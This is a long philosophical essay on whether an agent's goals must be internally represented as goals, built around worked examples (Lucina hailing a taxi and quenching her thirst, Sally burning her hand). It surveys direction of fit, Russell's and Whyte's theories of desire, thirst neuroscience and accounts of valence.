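# Must an Agent's Goals Be Represented as Goals?

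## What it would mean to represent a goal as a goal

A goal is an outcome toward which an agent's behaviour is directed. Most writers on the subject agree that some animals have goals, as people do, and more guardedly say the same of some machines. They disagree about whether some state inside the agent must represent the outcome, and whether that state must represent it as a goal. Suppose a woman, Lucina, is waving her arms in the street. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016), in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription*, point out that her movements have many actual and possible outcomes, such as attracting a passer-by's attention, hailing a taxi or exercising her body. Suppose she is after the taxi. The same movements stop the taxi and exercise her body, so something about Lucina must make the first outcome her goal and the second a side effect.

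Part of the difficulty is that "goal" can mean either the outcome to which an action is directed or the mental state that directs the action to that outcome. Sinigaglia and Butterfill use the word only for the outcome, which leaves open whether an agent could have a goal without any mental state that represents it. Writers who define a goal as a mental representation have already ruled out that possibility.

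### Content and satisfaction

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can get it wrong or go unfulfilled. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) gives the example of someone who thinks of going to see the *Nachtwacht* at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed. The person has the visit in mind even though it is impossible.

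The entry on *Propositional Attitudes* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the content of a representation through the conditions that would make it true or satisfied. A belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person wants it to be. These conditions can be quite specific. In the entry on *Desire* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009), a woman named Nora desires tea, which might mean having a cup soon without drinking it, having one someday without drinking it, drinking one soon, or drinking one someday. Presumably only drinking one soon would satisfy her desire. This can be true even if Nora has never spelled it out, and the entry treats an owl that wants a vole in the same way.

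However, it is often unclear exactly what a goal's content includes. Nora might protest if the tea turned out to be stale or laced with arsenic. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same problem with a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or only an end to hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure of it shows how well an observer's model fits the system. Someone who believes in inner goals will reply that the content of the mouse's own representation determines which goal it has. This is an attraction of the view, but anyone who finds an internal state must still establish whether it stands for this cheese or for food in general.

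### Direction of fit

Lucina can believe that a taxi has stopped or want one to stop. These states have nearly the same content, but a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire or an intention. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The standard illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his purchases, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't match them, the mistake is in the list.

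Michael Smith tried to define the difference between belief and desire by what each state does. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp object that if having the perception already involves believing that not-*p*, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If the perception is a mere appearance, the test gives wrong results. An experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Desires can fail the test too. A fair-weather football fan wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it as soon as they begin to lose.

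One might instead distinguish the two states by what they *ought* to do. A person ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may properly keep a desire that is unfulfilled. Sobel and Copp object that this presupposes the difference between being true and being satisfied, which is what needed explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus. Direction of fit therefore works better as a name for the difference between wanting and believing than as an explanation of what produces it. The name is still useful, since nobody in the dispute denies that the shopper and the detective stand in different relations to their lists.

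The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2016) argues in *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* that goals, in the psychological sense, are the same kind of representation as beliefs, used in a different way. The same visual image can serve on one occasion as a belief about how things are and on another as a state of the world to achieve. His reason is that an agent must be able to tell when it has succeeded. It believes it has succeeded when its beliefs match what it wanted, and the two could not match if they were different kinds of representation.

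Changing one parameter may be enough to make a representation work as a desire instead of a belief. *Direction of fit*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shakes hands and starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go. The parameter sets how much the robot revises that expectation in response to the other person's hand. When it is high, the expectation works as a belief, because the robot revises it to fit the hand, and the handshake is limp. When it is low, the expectation works as a desire, because the robot holds to it and forces the hand to comply.

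Kalis and colleagues reach a similar view from research on decisions. "Start exercising daily" can be a person's goal, a plan, or an option she is still considering, and only its role in her decision-making distinguishes these cases. If this is right, "represented as a goal" can mean either that a representation of an outcome functions as a goal or that the representation's content includes the claim that the outcome is a goal. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

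### Explicit and tacit

A further distinction is whether an agent represents a content explicitly. An explicit representation is a distinct internal state that carries the content and can be read, moved or changed on its own. It is like a diary entry. If Lucina has written "taxi to the station, 9.15" in her diary, she can read the entry, copy it to another page or change the time without touching anything else.

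Now suppose that her parents drilled her as a child to leave the house ten minutes early, and she still does so without thinking. The habit makes her punctual, yet there may be no separate state in her that stands for punctuality. Punctuality would then be a tacit goal, one that a system's workings serve without any distinct state standing for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a tacit goal is a represented goal. Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor drew different lessons from a chess program that seemed to have a tacit goal.

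### Four claims about Lucina

Someone who says that stopping a taxi is Lucina's goal may mean any of the following.

1. The behavioural claim: her behaviour reliably tends toward a taxi's stopping.
2. The representational claim: a state inside her represents a taxi's stopping and directs her behaviour toward it.
3. The evaluative claim: she also represents a taxi's stopping as good, or as something to be done.
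4. The self-ascription claim: she represents a taxi's stopping as her own goal.

All four are usually true of an adult hailing a taxi, so they are easy to confuse. Only some are true of certain other agents, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Dispositionalists, who hold that having a belief or desire is nothing more than having certain dispositions, usually have the behavioural claim in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their view "superficial" in the sense that ascribing a desire does not commit one to any particular state of the mind or brain. The simplest version of the view counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not desire to. Many dispositionalists therefore say that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* likely to bring it about. This excludes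 the stutter but relies on beliefs, and a critic will ask whether beliefs can play that role without being internal representations. Behavioural tests can also miss a goal that an agent has, because an agent with a faulty picture of its surroundings may pursue a goal sensibly and never reach it. This is one reason why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats such tests as insufficient.

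When cognitive psychologists and neuroscientists say that an agent has a goal, they mostly mean that it represents the outcome it wants. The neuroscience paper *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if the agent knows what its actions cause and selects them using internally generated representations of desired outcomes. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals in this sense from functions. A function is a result that helps to reproduce the feature or behaviour that causes it. The result explains why the feature or behaviour exists, even if nothing in the organism anticipates it.

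Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasise what such representations let an agent do. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up at the start. If she also wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps, she will add stretching to her routine. Goals combine with other goals and with new knowledge, and Abel and Ho use a simple example to show that patterns of behaviour combine less well. A rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging the best routes for these two goals might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, it must combine the goals first and then work out a route. An agent that can do this seems to have something to combine besides its habits of movement. The example supports the representational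 claim for agents with this ability, but leaves open whether the claim holds for simpler ones.

The psychologist Bernhard Hommel warns in *GOALIATH* (2021) that when an observer describes a hand's path as an attempt to grasp a cup, the goal is in the first place in the observer's head, and whether anything in the agent corresponds to it is an empirical question. He cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which have a few parts wired so that a light makes them move as if they had preferences. Hommel nevertheless thinks that humans differ from the vehicles, partly because of brain-imaging experiments in which participants' movements brought up pictures of faces or houses. Brain areas that code for faces became active before a movement that would produce a face, and likewise for houses, so people code the expected outcome before they act. Hommel grants that this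 activity might be a by-product, whereas the representational claim requires that the state direct the behaviour.

Plato, Aristotle and Kant all held some version of the evaluative claim that desire aims at what the agent takes to be good. More recently, Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have proposed that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, much as a face may look like a particular person's before one has formed any judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. Castelfranchi adds that some goals are disagreeable duties with nothing attractive in them. He still thinks that goals need value, because an agent has to rank incompatible goals. But the ranking might consist in how strongly each goal influences choice, without the agent representing any of them as good.

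The self-ascription claim is the most demanding. The closest idea in philosophy is the second-order desire, which Harry Frankfurt made central to being a person. For example, I might want to shout at a drunken reveller outside my window and also want not to act on that desire. To have the second desire, I must represent the first. It does not follow that every creature with desires can represent them.

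Sinigaglia and Butterfill draw a useful distinction, though their subject is how we understand other people's actions. To ascribe a goal in the full sense, an observer must represent an action, an outcome, and the relation between them that makes the outcome the action's goal. But an observer may also *capture* that relation without representing it, if some process ensures that the outcome she represents is in fact the goal. They suggest how the motor system could do this. When the observer watches a hand move, she represents a possible outcome, such as the grasping of a particular ball, in the same motor terms she would use to grasp it herself. This triggers planning-like processes that predict how the movement will continue. If the prediction fails, the representation of that outcome weakens, so the outcomes that remain represented tend to be the real goals. The motor system never represents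 anything *as* a goal, because it doesn't represent intentions, functions or any other relation that makes an outcome a goal.

They describe a parallel in one's own actions. When an outcome is represented in Lucina's motor system, the representation's role in controlling her arm normally ensures that the outcome is a goal of her action. This relation between outcome and action holds because of how the system works, and she need not represent it. In their terms, the representational claim requires only that the relation be captured, while the self-ascription claim requires Lucina to represent it.

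Researchers can overlook this difference when choosing a method. Hommel observes that studies of motivation commonly ask participants what their goal is and then check whether they act accordingly. The answer is direct evidence of a self-ascribed goal, but it is a further hypothesis that the same state, or any state with the same content, also directs the behaviour.

### Future objects and past consequences

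Psychologists start from unusually different definitions of a goal. Andrew Elliot and James Fryer found that their colleagues used the word "goal" constantly but seldom defined it. In their own definition, which Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) discuss in *On Having a Goal*, they proposed that a goal is a "cognitive representation of a future object" which the organism is committed to approach or avoid, and that this representation causally influences present behaviour. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a chapter for students, defines a goal more briefly as "the cognitive representation of a desired state". James Austin and Jeffrey Vancouver use the broadest definition, which counts all internal representations of desired states as goals, from the set point for body temperature to elaborate pictures of a future life.

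The word "desired" in such definitions is ambiguous. It may describe the role the representation plays, in which case the definition makes only the representational claim. It may instead be part of what the agent represents, in which case the definition also makes the evaluative claim. A set point for body temperature could meet the definition only on the first reading, if at all.

Behaviour analysts, who explain behaviour by its history of consequences, reject the inner image. B. F. Skinner held that a man who says he is looking for his glasses has no current goal that we need to consider. He took the remark to be short for something like "when I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses". William Baum treated the goal as a quality of the behaviour. On his view, walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are different activities, and the destination is part of each. Both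 sides accept that a cause must come before its effect, so a future taxi cannot move Lucina's arms now. Elliot and Fryer take the cause to be a present image, while Skinner takes it to be past reinforcement.

Ramnerö and Törneke, themselves behaviour analysts, see weaknesses in both positions. Past consequences cannot easily explain the pursuit of world peace, which nobody has experienced, and people often state goals and do nothing about them. They object to the representational view on the grounds that the future has no objective features, so a goal has nothing to *re*-present. This assumes that every representation must copy something that exists, as the detective's record does, but the shopper's list is definite even though it names goods he has not yet bought. Their stronger objection is that psychologists have no agreed definition of "mental representation", so a definition of "goal"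 that relies on the term is vague too.

Ramnerö and Törneke propose that goal-directed behaviour is behaviour under the influence of goal statements, spoken aloud or silently to oneself. A goal statement works as a rule that specifies what to do and what will result. They do not regard this as a theory of representation. But when a person silently tells herself that she will complete ten tasks, her statement is a present state of hers, it is about something, and it can go unfulfilled, which is most of what the other side requires. The proposal also ties goal-directed behaviour to language, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that rats have goals.

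### Consciousness

Whether an agent is conscious of its goal is a separate question from all four claims. A person can want for months to propose to a partner while thinking of it only now and then. Kalis and colleagues note that even considering an option need not be conscious. Hommel largely leaves conscious experience out of his theory because he sees little evidence that it triggers the processes that control action. The self-ascription claim does not require continuous consciousness of the goal either, since a woman who has known for years that she is trying to become a surgeon still knows it when she is asleep.

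Some philosophers would resist the separation. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget favour the view that intentionality, or being about something, is grounded in conscious experience, and Galen Strawson holds that desiring anything requires consciousness. If they are right, an agent without experience could satisfy the behavioural claim but none of the others. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) dismisses the view about intentionality as a nonstarter because so much intentionality is unconscious. Even if the view is correct, consciousness would be necessary for representing a goal but would not determine what the agent represents. A creature could be conscious of the cheese in front of it without having any thought about its own goals.

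## A thirsty person: direct, semi-direct and indirect satisfaction of a goal

Lucina comes home thirsty and wants to be rid of her thirst. She has this goal consciously in mind and it matters to her, so probably nobody would deny that she represents it. She also has in mind a glass of water on the table and the tap in the kitchen. Both attract her because she is thirsty, but they relate to her goal in different ways.

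1. Direct satisfaction: the content is the goal's own fulfilment. "My thirst is gone" satisfies Lucina's goal directly.
2. Semi-direct satisfaction: the content is one way of realising the goal among several. "I quench my thirst with this glass" satisfies it semi-directly, and a cup of tea might have done as well.
3. Indirect satisfaction: the content is a means to the goal. "I walk to the tap" satisfies it indirectly, since the walk quenches nothing but puts water within reach.

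In each case the content has to come true. Merely thinking of quenched thirst leaves Lucina as thirsty as she was.

These names are only a convenience. The established division is of desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts into intrinsic, instrumental and realizer desires. An intrinsic desire is for something the person wants at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is for a means to something else. A realizer desire, which Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder discussed in 2014, is for something that would count as one way of realizing what the person intrinsically desires. One desire can belong to more than one kind. For example, a father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

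A realizer desire is easy to mistake for an instrumental one. The person who wants not to shout at the drunken reveller, for example, might hold back so that nobody throws rocks at his window, in which case holding back is a means. But if he holds back because he wants to be civil, holding back *is* civil behaviour, and nothing further has to happen for him to have been civil.

Drinking the glass fits this pattern only on one reading of Lucina's goal. If her goal is the act of quenching her thirst, then drinking this glass is a way of doing it. If her goal is the state of having no thirst, then drinking causes that state and is strictly speaking a means, though a much closer one than the walk. In ordinary speech, "getting rid of thirst" can mean either. But the goal can be met on the first reading and not on the second, because Lucina may finish the glass and still be thirsty.

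### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a neighbour tells Lucina that the water company has shut off the supply. She no longer wants to walk to the tap, but she still wants the glass on the table and still wants to be rid of her thirst. If the neighbour is wrong, the walk would have served her goal, but she still doesn't want to take it. If the supply is off and nobody has told her, she wants to take a walk that won't help. Her instrumental desire therefore depends on what she believes about the tap, not on whether the walk would actually be useful.

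If someone leaves the tap unchanged but replaces the water with cold tea, Lucina may drink the tea just as happily, because it realises the same goal. If she protests, she probably wanted the water for some further reason, such as avoiding caffeine. Seawater would not realise the goal, because drinking it would leave her thirstier.

In the final case, Lucina has stopped at a fountain on the way home and arrives no longer thirsty. She no longer wants the glass or the tap, although her beliefs about them have not changed. (A rat may first have to taste the drink again when it is no longer thirsty, which psychologists call incentive learning.) The dependence runs one way, since losing interest in the tap did not affect her thirst. This is good evidence that she wanted the glass and the tap for the sake of ending her thirst.

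The encyclopedia attributes such patterns to conscious or unconscious reasoning. If a person wants an outcome and concludes that something would bring it about, or make it more likely, she comes to want that thing too. If she is rational, her new desire is stronger the more she wants the outcome and the more useful the thing seems. Lucina will cross town for water when she is very thirsty, but may stay on the sofa if she is only slightly thirsty and doubts the tap will help.

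Philosophers disagree about whether this story describes a mechanism. Those who see the mind as a causal network suppose that Lucina acquires a further state, a desire to walk to the tap. Those who see it as a matter of interpretation say only that if we describe her as wanting to end her thirst and believing that the tap would help, we should also describe her as wanting to walk there. On the interpretive view, the three tests show which descriptions fit Lucina, without showing that she has three separate states in her head.

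### Getting what one wants

In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue against the seemingly obvious principle that a desire is satisfied when its content comes true. Stated exactly, the principle is that whenever someone wants *p*, one of her desires is satisfied in every possible situation in which *p* holds, and in no other. In their example, Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator has gone off, and she leaves it there. Their argument is roughly as follows.

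1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk.
2. Nothing stands between Millie and the spoiled milk, yet she is not disposed to drink it.
3. So she has no desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy.
4. But she does want to drink milk, so the principle is false.

A defender of the principle will naturally reply that Millie spoke loosely and really wants *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown contrast her with Brigitte, who lives just outside the city limits of Paris and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if pressed, but Millie does not, because she wants to drink milk and also wants to drink fresh milk. The defender must therefore insist that Millie does not, strictly speaking, want to drink milk, which is hard to believe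 when she has just sincerely said that she does.

If they are right, fewer things satisfy Lucina's goal semi-directly than its wording suggests. Drinking from a puddle might quench her thirst, but it would not give her what she wanted. Her goal can exclude puddles even if she has no inner list of acceptable drinks, because her readiness to accept some drinks and refuse others may be enough.

It also matters whether her goal is a desire or an intention. Mikhail Kissine's *Direction of fit* (2007), which shares its title with the essay on the handshaking robot, sets out John Searle's distinction between the two. A desire for a glass of water is satisfied however the glass arrives, but an intention must bring about its own fulfilment. If I intend to lift my arm and someone hoists it with a rope and pulley, my intention has not succeeded. If a friend hands Lucina a glass as she sets off for the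 kitchen, she gets the drink she desired but does not carry out her intention to fetch one.

### Russell's restless animals

So far we have assumed that Lucina's goal is to end her thirst. But walking to the kitchen also gives her some exercise, and as with the taxi, something must make ending her thirst the goal rather than getting exercise. The obvious answer is that ending her thirst is the outcome she has in mind.

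Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), called the view behind this answer "radically mistaken". He proposed to identify what an animal desires from the course of its behaviour. A "behaviour-cycle" is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. On this account, Lucina desires a drink because she is restless until she has one and settles down afterwards.

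Russell's main reason was that the thought of the end is often absent. A bird building its first nest cannot foresee the whole series of actions that ends with grown young, so an impulse must prompt each step. A hungry animal's search for food is poor evidence that it is thinking of food. People absorbed in a book can eat without noticing and stop when their hunger has gone. Russell concluded that the basic element in desire is a push away from discomfort, and that an animal that reflects on its behaviour mistakenly thinks it had the final situation in mind throughout. He also took from psychoanalysis the observation that people sincerely say they are pursuing one end while their actions serve another.

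Russell allowed that some desires are more definite than others. Hunger requires only food in general, but he observed that seeing a particular piece of food raises a desire that requires eating that piece. If the glass on the table affects Lucina in this way, drinking from it, which began as one way of achieving her goal, has become a goal in its own right.

### The punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to Russell's account of desire with an example. Suppose I want an apple, but someone punches me in the stomach and I lose my appetite. Russell's account implies that I wanted the punch all along, because it ended my desire.

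Russell should have anticipated this objection, because in 1913 he had used much the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge, as Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and, on the way, falling into a coal-cellar where the dog had also fallen. He finds the dog, but nobody would say he had known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's later theory of desire seems to imply that he wanted to fall into the cellar.

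Russell could reply that the punch is an accident, which interrupts the cycle without completing it. But according to Griffin, we can tell an interruption from a completion only if we already know what the person wanted. For example, if someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple, their behaviour looks exactly like a successful search for an apple.

Another reply is that the purpose of a behaviour-cycle may be the result that tends to end cycles of that kind. Searches for apples do not tend to end in punches, so a punch would not count as their purpose. Griffin objects that before we can count how often searches for apples end in a given result, we must know which pieces of behaviour are searches for apples, and this is what the theory was supposed to explain. Even if we could sort behaviour into kinds, the theory would get incompetent agents wrong, because it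 would imply that a police force that rarely catches anyone wants criminals to escape.

Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), finds two objections in Wittgenstein's example of the punch and thinks that Russell can answer only one. A desire may cease, as when a person gives up on having spaghetti. It may be satisfied, when what the person did brings pleasure or relief. Or it may be fulfilled, when its content comes true. Russell can deal with the punch by requiring that relief result from the behaviour that the discomfort set off. But relief and fulfilment can still occur without each other. Someone can get the ham sandwich she wanted and feel no better, or get a cheese sandwich and enjoy it more than she would have enjoyed the ham. Wittgenstein noted that we sometimes say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", which would make no sense if the wish was for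 whatever would bring relief. In his view, what would fulfil a wish is fixed before anyone finds out what brings relief.

Lucina's case is more favourable to Russell than the apple case. If all she wants is to be rid of her thirst, a punch that took it away would give her what she wants, even if it was unwelcome in other ways. Wittgenstein's objection works because getting an apple is different from losing the appetite for one. It would also apply to Lucina if she wanted a *drink*.

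### Whyte's repair

Jamie Whyte kept Russell's idea that getting what one wants makes the desire go away, and added a second condition. His account is part of his "success semantics", a theory that explains what beliefs and desires are about by how they combine to produce successful action. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the account for the simplest desires. An outcome is what a desire is for if the desire causes an action, the action causes the outcome, the outcome ends the desire, and this makes the desire more likely to cause the same action in future.

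The punch no longer counts as satisfaction because, although it may end Lucina's thirst, she will not look for a punch the next time she is thirsty. Chandler's own example is a pint of sour milk, which can end a desire for food without encouraging anyone to drink another. A glass of water passes both parts of the test. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, explains that it is enough if the outcome *would* strengthen the behaviour, even if no learning takes place, so a person can want something she has never had.

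Sometimes a person still wants something after getting it. Lucina, for example, drinks a cup of tea and wants more. Whyte answers that her desire for that cup has gone, and that a desire for a second cup has either replaced it or been there from the beginning. This is plausible for tea, but it makes the account depend on how one counts desires.

Imitations cause more trouble. Shojaeenejad describes fake chocolate that tastes, smells and crunches like real chocolate. It makes the person's desire go away and encourages her to buy it again, but she wanted real chocolate. Whyte responded by adding the condition that the outcome would still have these effects however much the person's perception improved. With sharper senses, she would notice the fake. But she might also notice differences that have nothing to do with what she wants, such as differences between subatomic particles. Deciding which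 improvements are relevant seems to require already knowing what she wants.

Shojaeenejad avoids the fake chocolate counterexample by starting with desires for the agent's own sensations. Fake chocolate does fulfil a desire for a chocolate-like taste. The wish to be rid of a dry, uncomfortable feeling is a good candidate for such a desire, but the desire for water has to come later in the account.

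The other difficulty is extending the account from these simple desires to the rest. People want things that could never strengthen their behaviour, such as to be cremated or for their distant descendants to prosper. Whyte planned to explain these desires in two further steps. The first was to define a belief as true in whatever circumstances would make the actions it helps to cause succeed, whichever desire it combines with. The second was to define each remaining desire as a desire for whatever its actions are guaranteed to bring about when the beliefs behind them are true.

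Chandler argues that the plan cannot get started. Suppose we know only what Lucina's thirst is for. Her belief that the tap works can combine with that thirst, but also with her desire to fill a vase or wash her hands. To say what would make the belief true, we have to know what all these desires are for, including the ones we hoped to use the belief to explain. If the belief combined only with her thirst, the circle would vanish, but the belief could not then help us explain any other desire.

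Shojaeenejad proposes building the account in levels, using the simplest desires to explain the first beliefs and those beliefs to explain further desires. He also requires only that a true belief make success more likely. The levels avoid Chandler's circle if a few desires are enough to settle what the first beliefs are about. Thirst alone may not be enough, since it would not distinguish the belief that the tap gives water from the belief that it gives something drinkable.

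### Relief before the water arrives

Thirst usually begins when the blood becomes too concentrated, and a rise of one or two per cent is enough. Nerve cells in a small brain region called the subfornical organ respond to this change, and in mice their activity drives drinking. If thirst depended on the blood alone, a thirsty animal would keep drinking until the water had left the gut and diluted its blood, which takes about ten minutes.

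In fact, relief comes much sooner. Christopher Zimmerman, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded these cells in mice for *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (2016). When a thirsty mouse began to drink, the cells' activity fell almost immediately and was low within about a minute, well before the blood had changed. The early signals came from the mouth and throat. In 2019 the same laboratory reported that when thirsty mice drank strongly salted water, the cells' activity fell at first, as it did with plain water, but rose again within minutes, once signals about the salt had arrived from the gut. Much older experiments on dogs gave similar results. Physiologists made an opening in the gullet so that swallowed water ran out before it reached the stomach. The dogs drank, stopped for a while as if they had had enough, and then began again.

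The early signal works like a forecast, and salted water makes the forecast wrong. If the goal is to restore the body's water, relief comes before the goal is fulfilled, and sometimes when it never will be. If the goal is only to stop feeling thirsty, relief fulfils it for as long as the relief lasts.

These timings are awkward for Whyte if thirst is a desire for water in the body. On his account, a desire must be for what ends it, and the blood is diluted too late to end the drinking. Swallowing would be a better candidate for what thirst is a desire for. Whyte could answer that swallowing alone doesn't really end thirst, because the dogs soon started drinking again. He would then need to say how long a desire must be absent before it counts as ended.

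Some philosophers would look to biology instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a family of theories, due to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, on which a desire is for whatever its biological function is to bring about. Thirst presumably exists because it kept animals' bodies supplied with water, so on this approach thirst is for water in the body, even when salted water brings relief. However, Castelfranchi calls this kind of result a function, not a goal, because nothing in the animal has to anticipate it.

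With a person, we could also offer a pill that removes the feeling of thirst but leaves her dehydrated, and explain what it does. If Lucina takes it and is content, she wanted only to be rid of the feeling. If she refuses it, or takes it and still goes to the tap, she wanted water as well. Nobody could explain this choice to the mice, so their early relief doesn't show whether they wanted only to be rid of the feeling or wanted water as well.

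### "My goal is to drink"

Lucina can do almost everything described so far without thinking "my goal is to drink". She has to represent her thirst, or at least feel it, to want it gone, but she can do that without thinking of anything as a goal. She needs some grasp of the connection between the tap and a drink to set off for the kitchen. She needs only to notice that her thirst has gone to stop, and on Russell's view even that is unnecessary.

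Russell treated the thought as an addition to the desire. He defined conscious desire as desire together with a true belief about what will bring relief, and stressed that people can be wrong about what will. Lucina might think she is hungry and reach for the biscuits when only water would relieve her. Her thirst would still influence her behaviour while she was mistaken, and she would discover her mistake much as an observer would, by seeing what brought relief.

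Baumann thinks desire and relief are more closely related in people who have beliefs about their own desires. It sounds paradoxical to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me in any way." He argues that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would be at least somewhat satisfying. This is a link between two beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a creature that has desires but no beliefs about them.

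Lucina needs the thought when she has to deal with the desire itself. Suppose she is having an operation in the morning and her doctor has told her not to drink. She still wants the water, but she also wants not to act on that desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such second-order desires are usually instrumental, and Lucina has hers because she wants the operation to go safely. To have this second-order desire, she must represent her desire to drink. On an ordinary evening, she could go from the door to the glass without representing it.

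## A burnt hand: whether valuation is a description, a command or a role

Sally burns her finger on a hot pan while making a grilled cheese sandwich. She pulls her hand away, runs cold water over the burn and later takes a painkiller. She seems to do all this because the pain is unpleasant. Information about her finger would not be enough to explain it all, because she might learn of the burn and not care. In *Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect*, Aydede and Fulkerson (2019) use Sally's case to ask what this unpleasantness is and how it gives her a reason to act.

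Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling its valence. Valence is one form of valuation, which marks a content as good or bad for the agent and so lets it influence the agent's choices. Carruthers (2023) writes in *On Valence* that everyone in the debate accepts that pain has two components that can occur separately. A sensory component represents damage and its location, and negative valence makes the pain hurt. There are three main accounts of what valence is.

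1. Evaluativism: Sally's pain is unpleasant because it represents the burn as bad for her. Like a belief, this representation can be true or false.
2. Imperativism: her pain is unpleasant because it contains a command, such as "less of this!" Like a desire, a command can go unfulfilled but cannot be false.
3. The functional account: her pain is unpleasant because of what her mind does with the sensory information about the burn. No special content is needed.

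### What each account claims

David Bain defends evaluativism about pain, and Carruthers extends it to every pleasant or unpleasant state. On his version, valence represents adaptive value, roughly how far a thing helps or harms an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. Sally doesn't need the concept of badness, let alone of adaptive value, to have a state that represents this. Carruthers compares valence to the sense of approximate number. People and many animals can see that one group has more members than another without any concept of number, and he thinks things can seem better or worse in a similarly primitive way.

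Imperativists disagree about what the command is. Colin Klein suggests that a pain in the foot might command a person not to put weight on it. He offers this as a theory of pain's sensory component and says he has no theory of its unpleasantness. On Manolo Martínez's theory of unpleasantness, the pain commands Sally to get rid of the disturbance in her finger. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, propose instead that the command is about the experience that contains it. On their view, an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" and a pleasant one "more of me!"

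*Loopy Regulations* (2019), by the same two philosophers, supports this proposal with the example of drinking coffee. The pleasure of the first sip motivates the drinker to take another, which produces more pleasure. Feelings often lead people to do things that change those feelings, and a command about the feeling would explain why. It would also explain why Sally takes a painkiller even though it doesn't heal her finger.

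Aydede and Fulkerson think unpleasantness consists in how the mind processes sensory information. This processing biases Sally towards stopping whatever is happening to her finger and prepares her muscles to act. It also assesses how much the burn matters, changes her later preferences and influences her decisions. They admit this list is a placeholder until neuroscientists supply a better one. In everyday terms, they compare the result to a felt desire for the burn to go away. Her senses keep registering the burn, so the desire stays frustrated, and the unpleasantness is this frustration.

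### Carruthers's comparison

Carruthers compares evaluativism with imperativism using what scientists know about feelings. When the brain assesses something as dangerous, the assessment triggers an urge to act and, separately, an unpleasant feeling. So the urge to pull away from the pan does not come from the unpleasantness. Carruthers thinks this counts against treating the unpleasantness, or negative valence, as a command about the world, such as "get away from that!", because doing so confuses valence with the urge. He therefore concentrates on commands about the experience itself.

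Imperativists see it as an advantage of their view that a command can motivate directly. On Carruthers's view, valence motivates indirectly. It influences a decision, the decision produces an intention, and the intention moves the person. Valence may also strengthen existing urges by drawing attention to the burn. He calls this point a draw, since both sides agree that valence works mainly through decisions when there is a decision to make.

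Even snails learn from good and bad outcomes. But a command about an experience refers to a mental state, and it is controversial whether any nonhuman animal can represent its own mental states. Here too, Carruthers replies on the imperativists' behalf that the command might pick out the experience simply as "this", which requires no concept of a mind.

Carruthers mainly argues that commands are unnecessary. Valence reliably varies with what is good or bad for the organism, and it has its role in learning and choice because it does so. On the leading theories of representation, this is enough for valence to represent value. Imperativists must therefore say that valence both describes and commands. But the description alone seems enough to explain learning and choice. If an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises the value it has stored for apples. When neuroscientists model a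 choice, they combine the value of each outcome with its likelihood and the effort required. Carruthers grants that one could restate both explanations using commands of different strengths, but he sees no reason to.

He also argues that if valence were an instruction to do something about an experience, we would expect to find it near the brain areas that plan movements or keep goals active. Researchers instead find negative valence mostly in networks that link the amygdala, the anterior insula and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. These networks are largely separate from the planning areas. The evidence is suggestive, but the argument assumes that a command has to be near the systems that carry it out, which an imperativist could deny.

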